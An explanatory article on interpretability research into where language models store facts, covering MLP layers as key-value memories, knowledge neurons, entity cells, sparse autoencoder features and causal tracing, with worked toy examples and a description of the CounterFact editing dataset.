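# Locating factual knowledge in large language models: causal tracing, knowledge neurons, and their use in editing and unlearning

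## What does it mean for a model to store a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it will usually put most of the probability on "Seattle". The network computes this using billions of numbers, called weights, rather than a list of landmarks. Training adjusted these weights until the network predicted its training text well. Localisation is the attempt to work out which weights, or which steps in the computation, are responsible for a given fact.

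Researchers try to locate facts in language models partly out of scientific curiosity and partly for practical reasons. If a fact is stored in a specific part of a model, an engineer could perhaps correct it (editing) or remove it (unlearning) without training a new model. How well this could work depends on what "stored" means, and people use the word in at least three ways. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model gets from a prompt to an answer.

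### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Before the first layer, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights in 28 layers, the Space Needle prompt becomes nine tokens. "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le", so the last subject token, the final token of the subject's name, is "le".

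The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The vector for one token after a given layer is a hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

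Here $h_i^{(l-1)}$ is the hidden state from the layer below. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer), which transforms each token's vector separately. A hidden state is a running sum of everything the layers so far have contributed at that token. Researchers usually call this sum the residual stream, an idea that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). GPT-2 applies the MLP layer after adding attention's output to the sum, whereas GPT-J runs the two in parallel. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the same equation for the newer LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

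After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state of the final token, "of", with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on this prompt.

In these models, attention draws only on the current token and earlier ones, which limits where a fact could be stored. When the network processes "le", the last token of "Space Needle", it has no access to "is in the city of". Whatever the MLP layers add at that token has to work for any question that follows about the Space Needle, such as its city or its height. If they do add the city there, only attention can carry it to "of", where the model predicts the next token.

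### The MLP layer as a memory

Attention has had most of the fame, but in the classic design the MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the weights inside the layers. Each consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Leaving out some constants, and writing $x$ for the vector that comes in, the output is

$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

The intermediate units between the two matrices are the neurons. Each neuron owns one row of the first matrix, call it $k_i$, and one column of the second, $v_i$. Multiplying out the matrices gives a sum over neurons:

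$$m = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,v_i$$

$\sigma(k_i \cdot x)$ is the neuron's activation. It is large when the input points in the same direction as $k_i$. The common choice of $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activation is zero when the input points away from $k_i$. The neuron adds its value vector, $v_i$, to the output in proportion to its activation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed interpreting this as a memory in which the rows of the first matrix are keys that detect patterns in the text, and the columns of the second are values that supply the associated content.

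A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose hidden states have just two numbers and the vocabulary has just two words. The first number is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Seattle". (The toy reads the answer straight off the subject's token, so it needs no attention.) The Space Needle arrives at the MLP layer as $x = (2, 1)$, which slightly favours Paris. The layer has two neurons:

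- Neuron 1 has key $(1, 1)$ and value vector $(0, 2)$. Its activation is $2 + 1 = 3$.
- Neuron 2 has key $(-1, 3)$ and value vector $(1, -1)$. Its activation is $-2 + 3 = 1$.

The output is $3 \times (0, 2) + 1 \times (1, -1) = (1, 5)$. Adding it to $x$ gives $(3, 6)$. Seattle now leads by three points, which softmax converts to a probability of about 95%. Neuron 1 raised Seattle's score by 6, while neuron 2 lowered it by 1 and raised the other score by 1.

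Geva and colleagues tested whether real MLP layers work this way, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the higher layers tended to respond to topics, such as television shows.

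The evidence on values was thinner. To read a value vector, the researchers converted it into a ranking of next words and checked whether the top word matched the one that actually followed in the key's strongest passage. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance but still a small minority of neurons. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined top word was not the top word of any single neuron. When a neuron did agree with its layer, the word was often something like "the" or "of". A layer's output is exactly a sum of value vectors, but the claim that each one holds a readable piece of content has partial empirical support. These experiments also tested patterns in text rather than facts about named things.

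Meng and colleagues took up the memory idea but dropped the neuron as its unit. In their version the key for a fact is the whole pattern of activations across the layer's neurons, and the second matrix as a whole maps that pattern to the content. An old construction, the Hebbian memory, shows how one matrix can hold many such pairs. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives it as

$$W = \sum_j v_j\,k_j^{\top}$$

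where each $k_j$ is now the complete input pattern for one fact and $v_j$ the complete output. Multiply $W$ by one of the keys, say $k_1$, and the result is $\sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_1)$. If the keys have length one and are nearly at right angles to each other, every term but the first almost vanishes and $v_1$ comes out, plus a little interference from the rest. All the facts share all the entries of the matrix. On this reading it makes sense to ask which layer holds a fact, but possibly not which neuron.

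Newer models complicate the picture slightly. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two input vectors instead of one and multiplies their results together. As *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) sets out, the output is still a sum of value vectors weighted by activations:

$$m = \sum_i f(w_{gate,i} \cdot x)\,(w_{up,i} \cdot x)\,v_i$$

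The "key" is now a pair of vectors. The activation can also be negative, so a neuron can subtract its value vector as well as add it.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random invented facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations each. The models stored the facts in the embeddings, the vectors looked up for each subject before the first layer. Each subject's embedding was roughly a sum of its answers, and the MLP layer picked out the answer for the given relation. To check this, the researchers froze the trained network, made up a new set of facts, and wrote them into the subject embeddings alone. The unchanged MLP layer then answered many questions about the new facts, which it could not have done if it were a lookup table of the facts it was trained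 on.

It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues could read many attributes off the subject's hidden state with a simple linear map. When the subject was a person, the map scored 0.44 on the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, where 1 would mean the right answer always ranked first. The layers in between apparently contribute something, which fits the older view reasonably well. But these results are correlations, and nobody repeated the swap of facts in a full-sized model.

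### Three meanings of "stored"

Someone who says that a model stores a fact in a certain place may be answering any of these questions:

1. Which weights did training change when the model learned the fact?
2. Which activations carry the fact while the model processes a prompt?
3. Which weights can one change to make the model give a different answer?

In the toy model, the three questions have different answers. Suppose that before training on the Space Needle, neuron 1 had the key $(-1, -1)$ and everything else was as above. Its activation would have been zero, the final hidden state $(3, 0)$, and the answer Paris. Training then changed only that key, to $(1, 1)$, so the weights that changed in learning are the key of neuron 1. During a run, the activation of neuron 1 carries the fact, followed by the hidden state $(3, 6)$. Many edits would alter the answer, such as changing neuron 1's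 value vector to $(2, 0)$. An edit to neuron 2 can also work, even though that neuron had no part in learning the fact and never carried it. If neuron 1 is left alone and neuron 2's value vector is changed to $(9, -1)$, the final hidden state becomes $(11, 6)$ and the model answers Paris.

For real models, each question needs its own kind of experiment. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied the weights that learning changes. They trained existing models further on texts about 1,000 made-up film records, then ran the original model with the newly trained weights swapped in only at chosen tokens. Swapping them in at the first actor's name and at the final token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while swapping them in everywhere else recovered almost none. The method needs copies of the model from before and after the learning. No such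 clean pair exists for a fact such as the Space Needle's location, which a model picks up in its original training along with everything else.

Most of the well-known localisation work concerns activations instead. Causal tracing corrupts the subject's name in the prompt and tests which hidden states from the clean run restore the right answer. Nief and colleagues point out that this can't settle where learning put the fact, because a hidden state is a running sum, and replacing it also replaces whatever earlier layers added to it. The experiment shows that the information is present at that point, but does little to distinguish a layer that retrieved the information from its weights from one that passed it along. Hochman and colleagues observe that even "retrieval" is ambiguous, since it could mean a gradual build-up over many layers or the point at which the hidden state first contains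 enough to produce the answer.

Editing experiments test which weights can change the model's answer. Rank-one editing, for example, rewrites one matrix in one MLP layer. Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing and editing address different questions, and that a result from one need not confirm a result from the other. Wang and Veitch (2025), who studied model behaviour more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. If edits at random locations can work this well, a successful edit at a suspected location is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

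### Fact triples and CounterFact

To run these experiments on more than a few hand-picked examples, researchers need facts in a standard form, usually a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the object. The order of subject and object matters. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" behave as separate associations, and that changing both takes two edits.

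The same researchers built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records for testing edits. Each record pairs a true triple with a false object for the model to adopt. One of them asks for Gazi University to move from Turkey to Scotland:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The headquarters of Gazi University is in |
| True object | Ankara |
| False object | Glasgow |
| Paraphrase | Gazi University is headquartered in |
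| Neighbouring subject | Turkish Historical Society (also in Ankara) |

The paraphrase tests whether the model has learned a fact about the university, since a model that says "Glasgow" only after one exact string of words has learned little more than a phrase. The neighbouring subject tests whether the edit has spread too far. In the toy model, the edit to neuron 2 would also push every other subject that activates that neuron towards Paris, and a careless edit to a real model could likewise make it place other things in Ankara in Glasgow. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours that share the true object because they expected the model to represent them much like the subject, which makes them the most likely to be changed by mistake.

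The scoring is fairly lenient. An edit counts as successful if the false object becomes more probable than the true one, even if a third word is more probable than both. The "true object" is true of the world, but a given model may never have learned it. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, gave the false object a higher probability in 22% of the records. Those records are useless or misleading for a study of where facts are stored, since the model may not store the fact at all. Hase and colleagues therefore started from a tenth of the dataset and kept only the facts that GPT-J completed correctly, which left 652.

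## Do single neurons hold single facts?

The most precise answer to where a model stores a fact would be a short list of neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for finding such neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They worked with BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons in each. BERT fills in blanks, and its attention can use words on both sides of the blank, whereas attention in GPT-J can use only earlier words. For the fact triple (Ireland, capital, Dublin), BERT receives "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and the method looks for the neurons that contribute most to the prediction "Dublin".

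### Scoring one neuron

To score a neuron, Dai and colleagues set its activation to zero, raised it step by step to its normal value, and added up what each step did to the probability of the correct answer. Write $\bar{w}$ for the normal activation and $P(w)$ for the probability of the correct answer when the activation is $w$. The score is

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha$$

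Here $P'$ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes as the activation rises, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the neuron is off) to 1 (its normal activation). This is an adaptation of integrated gradients, a 2017 technique for working out how much each input to a network contributes to its output. In place of the exact integral, the researchers averaged the gradient over $m = 20$ evenly spaced points:

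$$\text{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar{w}}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)$$

The toy model from the previous section can show the arithmetic. There, neuron 1 had an activation of 3 and pushed the answer towards Seattle. If its activation is $w$ and nothing else changes, the final hidden state is $(3, 2w)$, and softmax gives Seattle a probability of $1/(1+e^{3-2w})$. With three steps instead of 20:

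| Activation of neuron 1 | Probability of Seattle | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

The gradients average 0.292, and multiplying by 3 gives a score of 0.877. Twenty steps give 0.905, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. When only one neuron changes, the integral always equals the drop in probability from switching that neuron off, and switching neuron 1 off cuts the probability of Seattle from about 95% to about 5%. The gradient at the normal activation alone would have given 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, which is far too low because the probability has levelled off near 100% by that point. Neuron 2, which lowers the probability of Seattle, scores −0.04.

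A neuron might raise the probability of "Dublin" for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as the grammar of the sentence calling for a noun. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues repeated the scoring on several phrasings of each fact. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then retained only those that recurred across most phrasings. They initially required a neuron to appear in 70% of the phrasings, then raised or lowered that threshold until each relation averaged two to five neurons per fact.

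The method found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, but in this last step the researchers had tuned it to find about that many. If a typical fact also depended weakly on 40 other neurons, the method might well still have returned four.

### The results on BERT

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on ParaRel, a collection of facts with expert-written paraphrases. After filtering, it supplied 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, with about nine phrasings each. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. For comparison, the researchers also changed neurons chosen only for their high activations. Zeroing those lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. The attribution method therefore finds neurons that affect the correct answer's probability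 much more than merely active ones do.

These are relative changes. A fall of 29% would lower an answer's probability from 0.60 to about 0.43, and the answer could easily remain the model's first choice.

The neurons were also more active on text that was likely to express their fact. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, and blanked out the object. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these sentences, compared with 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject. The neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) were most active on sentences that described Dublin as the capital, and much less active on a sentence that recommended it as a destination.

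Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons, while two facts with different relations shared almost none (0.09). Some of the neurons for Dublin therefore probably have to do with capitals in general. A rough count also suggests sharing. If all 27,738 facts have 4.13 neurons each, that makes about 114,600 assignments of neurons to facts, but BERT has only 36,864 neurons. Each neuron would have to serve about three facts even if the facts were spread evenly over the network. Most knowledge neurons were in the top layers, so neurons there would have to serve more than three on average.

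Dai and colleagues then tried to change and erase facts by editing these neurons. To change a fact, they took the value vectors of its knowledge neurons, subtracted the old object's embedding and added eight times the new object's. BERT stopped giving the old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the new one in 34.4%. The same operation on random neurons never produced the new answer. To erase people's birthplaces, they zeroed the value vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for that relation. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, doubled on birthplaces and rose by only 1.1% on other relations. They presented both experiments as proofs of concept and noted that all their facts had one-word answers.

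### Grammar has its neurons too

One way to test the neuron search is to apply it to something that isn't a fact about the world. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to grammatical number. In "Carl cures those horses", for example, the plural noun requires "those" rather than "that". The researchers took 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the determiner agrees with the noun, extracted 283 determiner-noun combinations, and ran the search on each combination in 1,000 different contexts.

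In BERT, the search found two neurons. It found one, in the tenth layer, for every combination with "these" or "those". It found the other, in the eleventh layer, for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% of combinations with "that". By the measures Niu and colleagues used, which included the number of neurons and how similar the scores were from prompt to prompt, grammatical number was about as localised as facts were, and it was in the same upper layers.

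Switching off the plural neuron made words such as "several", "both" and "two" less likely, and most singular modifiers more likely, although the search for it had involved only four determiners. It also made "scattered" less likely. English allows "scattered" with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but the word occurs more often with plurals. The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to appear together, which overlaps with the grammatical rule but isn't quite the same.

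None of this rules out that the neurons also hold facts. The more damaging finding is that changing the neurons often doesn't change the output as expected. Switching off the number neurons reversed BERT's choice of determiner in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cited earlier tests by Yao and colleagues, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. These results are compatible with the original ones on BERT. The neurons shift the probabilities, but the rest of the network usually still determines the answer.

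Niu and colleagues, who found related weaknesses in rank-one editing, concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. The first claim is harder to dismiss than the second, which depends on how strictly one defines "knowledge". A unit that makes "Dublin" more likely after "the capital of Ireland" does at least part of what people mean by storing the fact.

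In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons it takes to fully control a similar grammatical choice in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, "are" over "is" after a subject like "the parents". They ranked the MLP neurons by their contribution, left the top ones alone and fixed all the others at their average activation. About 200 neurons, a tiny part of the network but far more than two, were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

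### Rephrasing the question changes the neurons

The paraphrase filter rests on an assumption, namely that different wordings of one fact rely on the same neurons, apart from some noise. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption directly. They found the knowledge neurons for each wording separately, without a filter, and computed a consistency score:

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

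Suppose three wordings of a fact yield the neurons {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}. Only one of the four neurons, B, appears more than once, so the score is 0.25. The measure is generous because a neuron counts as consistent if it appears for just two wordings out of nine.

The scores were still low. The researchers classed facts that scored below a threshold as inconsistent, and repeated the test with three attribution methods. In GPT-2, 42% of the facts were inconsistent under all three methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. These percentages depend on the threshold, so the average scores are perhaps more informative. With Dai and colleagues' method, the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b had an average score of 0.03. The consistent ones averaged 0.16, so even for these, about five neurons in six appeared for only one wording.

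Chen and colleagues then zeroed the weights of the neurons they had found for a single wording, and checked whether the model also lost the fact under other wordings. The scores below are for LLaMA3-8b, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Facts | Neurons erased | Works on other wordings | Unrelated answers intact | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | From one wording | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
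| Inconsistent | From one wording | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | From all wordings | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons from one wording left the others almost untouched. Erasing the neurons from every wording worked ten times better, but it doubled the model's perplexity and spoiled half the answers to unrelated questions. A fairly good compromise was to rank neurons by their average score across wordings, minus a penalty for how much the score varied, and erase the top ones. This reached 0.30 on other wordings with a 9% rise in perplexity. So some neurons do contribute to a fact under many wordings and can be found, but they are a minority of those the attribution method picks out.

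Chen and colleagues proposed that knowledge neurons are tied to queries rather than to facts, and that attention selects which ones a query activates. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for a query, the activations of that query's knowledge neurons dropped, while those of neurons tied to other wordings barely changed. This is perhaps unsurprising, since attention supplies much of the input to MLP neurons.

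Other scoring methods also find many neurons per answer. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, scored each neuron by how much its output raises the logarithm of the answer's probability when added to the hidden state at its layer. In Llama-7B, zeroing the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons cut the average probability of the correct answer from 21.5% to 9.2%. Removing it almost entirely took about 300 units, of which 200 belonged to attention layers. (Zeroing 300 random ones did next to nothing.)

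Many of these neurons promote a type of answer. In GPT-2 large, one neuron's value vector promotes Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland, Belarus and other countries. Yu and Ananiadou found that, on average, 27.6% of the top neurons in GPT-2 large and 14.1% in Llama-7B ranked in the top 300 for more than half the questions of one type, such as those with a country or a colour as the answer. They also found that the neurons that contribute directly to an answer are all in deep layers and depend on neurons in shallow and middle layers to activate them. Zeroing 1,000 of these earlier neurons cut the answer's probability by about 95% in both models, even though most of them promote no recognisable answer on their own.

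### The same neurons for unrelated facts

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, goes further and argues that knowledge neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights, do not store facts at all. Balogh applied the attribution method to 20 factual prompts and listed the layer's 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". If these neurons held particular facts, the lists should have differed more.

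These neurons mostly push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", or suppress unsuitable candidates. For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the hidden state already favours "moon" before the last MLP layer. One group of neurons in that layer shifts the prediction towards "the", and the remaining neurons shift it back to "moon". Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average, with increases for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh compares the neurons to highway signs, which strongly affect where traffic goes but don't contain the destinations.

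The distinction between influence and storage is sound, but this experiment doesn't support it well. Under the scoring formula, switching off a single neuron with a positive score lowers the correct answer's probability, so switching off the 20 top-ranked neurons should usually lower it too. Perhaps the neurons interact strongly, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. Either way, they are a poor match for the neurons in BERT, whose removal reduced the probability and which hardly overlapped between relations. Balogh leaves open whether the BERT neurons are different in kind. The last layer of a small model is also an unlikely place to find stored facts if earlier layers have already retrieved them, as they had with "moon".

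### Neurons for people and places

The evidence so far suggests that neurons don't each hold one fact, but a neuron might still represent one *subject*. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", which would respond only to one particular person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched language models for a counterpart, which they call an entity cell.

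Their search differs from the knowledge-neuron method in two ways. It varies the relation and keeps the subject fixed, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". And it records activations at the last subject token, where Dai and colleagues had recorded them at the blank. The researchers first standardise each activation, by subtracting the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts and dividing by its standard deviation there. With $z$ for the standardised activation, the score is

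$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron's score is the square of its mean value divided by its standard deviation, both taken over the prompts about one subject. A neuron with values of 9, 10 and 11 scores about 122, while one with values of 2, 10 and 18 has the same mean but scores about 15. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole network is the candidate entity cell for that subject.

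For 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidate neurons lay in the first six of 28 layers, although nothing in the search favours early layers. The candidates were also fairly insensitive to spelling. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts.

To test whether the model relies on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by negative numbers. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons passed a test for this kind of selective damage. Multiplying by −3 is more drastic than switching a neuron off, because it reverses and triples the neuron's contribution. The result therefore shows that the neuron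 can block recall of Obama, but it is weaker evidence that recall normally depends on it.

In a second, more striking test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the hidden state at X to an average over many entities. They then set a single neuron to its typical activation for a particular entity, such as Obama. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, the correct answer ranked in the top five 63.3% of the time. Without the neuron, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%. The researchers improved the result by trying nine activation strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal one, and keeping the best.

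Qwen2.5-7B turns out to be the best case. A version of it with further training to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, but models from other families gave much weaker results:

| Model | Neurons passing the suppression test (of 200) | Of those, passing the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
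| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, the strongest of the others, suppressing one entity's neuron also damaged recall of the comparison entity. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, also had its candidate neurons in early layers, but changing their activations had less clear effects. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain this, but they did not test it. All the entities were famous, and a model might well handle obscure ones differently.

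### Access to an entity is not a store of facts

One neuron in the third layer of Qwen2.5-7B adds the same value vector whether the question concerns Obama's spouse or his birthplace, so something later in the network has to turn that vector into different answers. The experiments therefore do not show that the neuron contains everything the model knows about Obama.

The vector might be little more than an identifier, in which case the link from Obama to Hawaii lies in the weights of later layers. Or it might already contain many answers from which later layers select one, rather like the subject embeddings in Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer models. Suppressing the neuron would cause the same selective amnesia in both cases, so the amnesia doesn't show that the vector contained the facts.

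The list of neurons suggests that an entity cell acts as an identifier, or at least that it doesn't hold a complete bundle of facts. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share one entity cell, and Japan and the Empire of Japan share another. All four entities passed the suppression test. The facts about a city and a football club are very different, so if the model can answer questions about both, it must get some of the information from elsewhere. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to circuits spread over the network.

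They also tried to change a single fact, the name of Obama's spouse. Instead of adjusting the entity cell, they trained a new vector to add to the whole hidden state at that layer, with a penalty for disturbing six other facts about Obama, such as his place of birth. The experiment was exploratory and covered only one case, but it illustrates the practical difference between turning the entity cell up or down, which affects facts about Obama together, and editing, which usually aims to change one fact and leave the rest.

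These results are also compatible with the finding that knowledge neurons change with the wording. An entity cell acts early, at the name. The blank or final token, where the model produces the answer, also carries information about the question's phrasing, so it would be natural for the neurons active there to vary more.

### Do learned features work better than neurons?

If neurons are a poor unit for facts, perhaps the problem is the unit. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), and it surely knows more facts than that. Many researchers think that models cope by representing each concept as a pattern over many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering such patterns. It is a separate small network that takes in an activation vector $x$, converts it into a much longer list of numbers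 $f$, and rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder is trained to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping nearly all entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and researchers hope each feature corresponds to a single recognisable concept.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features with knowledge neurons in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Removing the most active features taken from the hidden state after the MLP layer cut the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing knowledge neurons. Removing a single feature cut it by about 60%, three times the effect of removing a single neuron. Features were also easier to interpret. Another language model's predictions of their activations correlated with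 the real ones at about 0.6, four times the average for neurons. Features taken from facts about a few relations stayed inactive on other facts, whereas the corresponding neurons were active on both.

Comparing neurons with hidden-state features is not quite fair, because a hidden state is a running sum of layer outputs, and removing a feature from it can remove far more than one layer's contribution. Features taken from the MLP activations themselves are a fairer comparison. Their effect was about 10% weaker than that of the best features, but still much stronger than that of the neurons.

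A second difficulty is that an autoencoder never rebuilds a vector perfectly. To remove a feature, Chen and colleagues replaced the original vector with a rebuilt one that lacked it, so some of the damage may come from the rebuilding. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* corrects for this by recording the rebuilding error $x - \hat{x}$ on the original input and adding it back every time. With that correction, inserting the autoencoder changes nothing until someone alters a feature.

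In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four autoencoders on 40 cities whose country and continent the model could correctly give. Replacing an early hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction was enough, alone, to make the model lose about 5% of its correct answers with the best autoencoder and nearly all of them with the worst.

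Their main test was whether features can separate two related facts. While the model processed a prompt about Paris, they gave the features that seem to encode a city's country the values they would have for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Doing the same with single coordinates of the hidden state (which the paper calls neurons, although they are not MLP neurons) scored about 70%, averaged over the fact that should change and the one that should stay. The best autoencoder matched this, and the other three did worse. Directions that the researchers trained specifically to separate country from continent scored about 95%. The model therefore represents the two facts separately, but not along its individual coordinates or the features these autoencoders found. GPT-2 Small is a weak model and these were early autoencoders, so the Gemma results may partly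 reflect better tools.

Arora and colleagues found two reasons why neurons had looked worse than features in earlier work on tracing a model's computations. First, researchers had often compared features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of with the neurons inside the layer. Using the neurons gave explanations about 100 times smaller. Second, integrated gradients was noisy in deep models. They replaced it with RelP, which temporarily treats the non-linear parts of the network as linear and needs one backward pass, where their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With both changes, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B did as well as autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement.

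Another experiment used a factual task, in which the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate step from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

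## How does causal tracing locate a fact, and what did it find?

Causal tracing works at a coarser scale than neuron attribution, which scores how much each neuron contributes to an answer. Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing alongside rank-one editing, treated the model as a grid of hidden states, one for each token at each layer, and tested which of them could restore a fact that the model had lost. For GPT-J and the nine-token Space Needle prompt, the grid has 9 × 28 = 252 hidden states.

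Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt, saves the output of one MLP layer, and inserts it while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. If this shifts the model's prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris", that output carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the experiment does not single out parts of the model that deal only with those shared features, whereas setting the activation to zero would disturb them too.

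Causal tracing doesn't need a second landmark. It uses the same prompt twice, once as it is and once with the subject obscured by random noise. (Some researchers use "causal tracing" for activation patching in general, but the original meaning is this narrower one.)

### Three runs of the model

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
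2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, which is enough to make the subject hard to recognise. The other words stay intact, so the model still receives "is in the city of".
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but overwrites the hidden state at one chosen token and layer with the one from the clean run. The model then computes everything that follows without further interference.

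The third run gives the result for one cell of the grid, so the experimenter repeats it for every other cell. Meng and colleagues also drew ten samples of noise for each text. At that rate, a full trace of the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J takes 2,520 restored runs.

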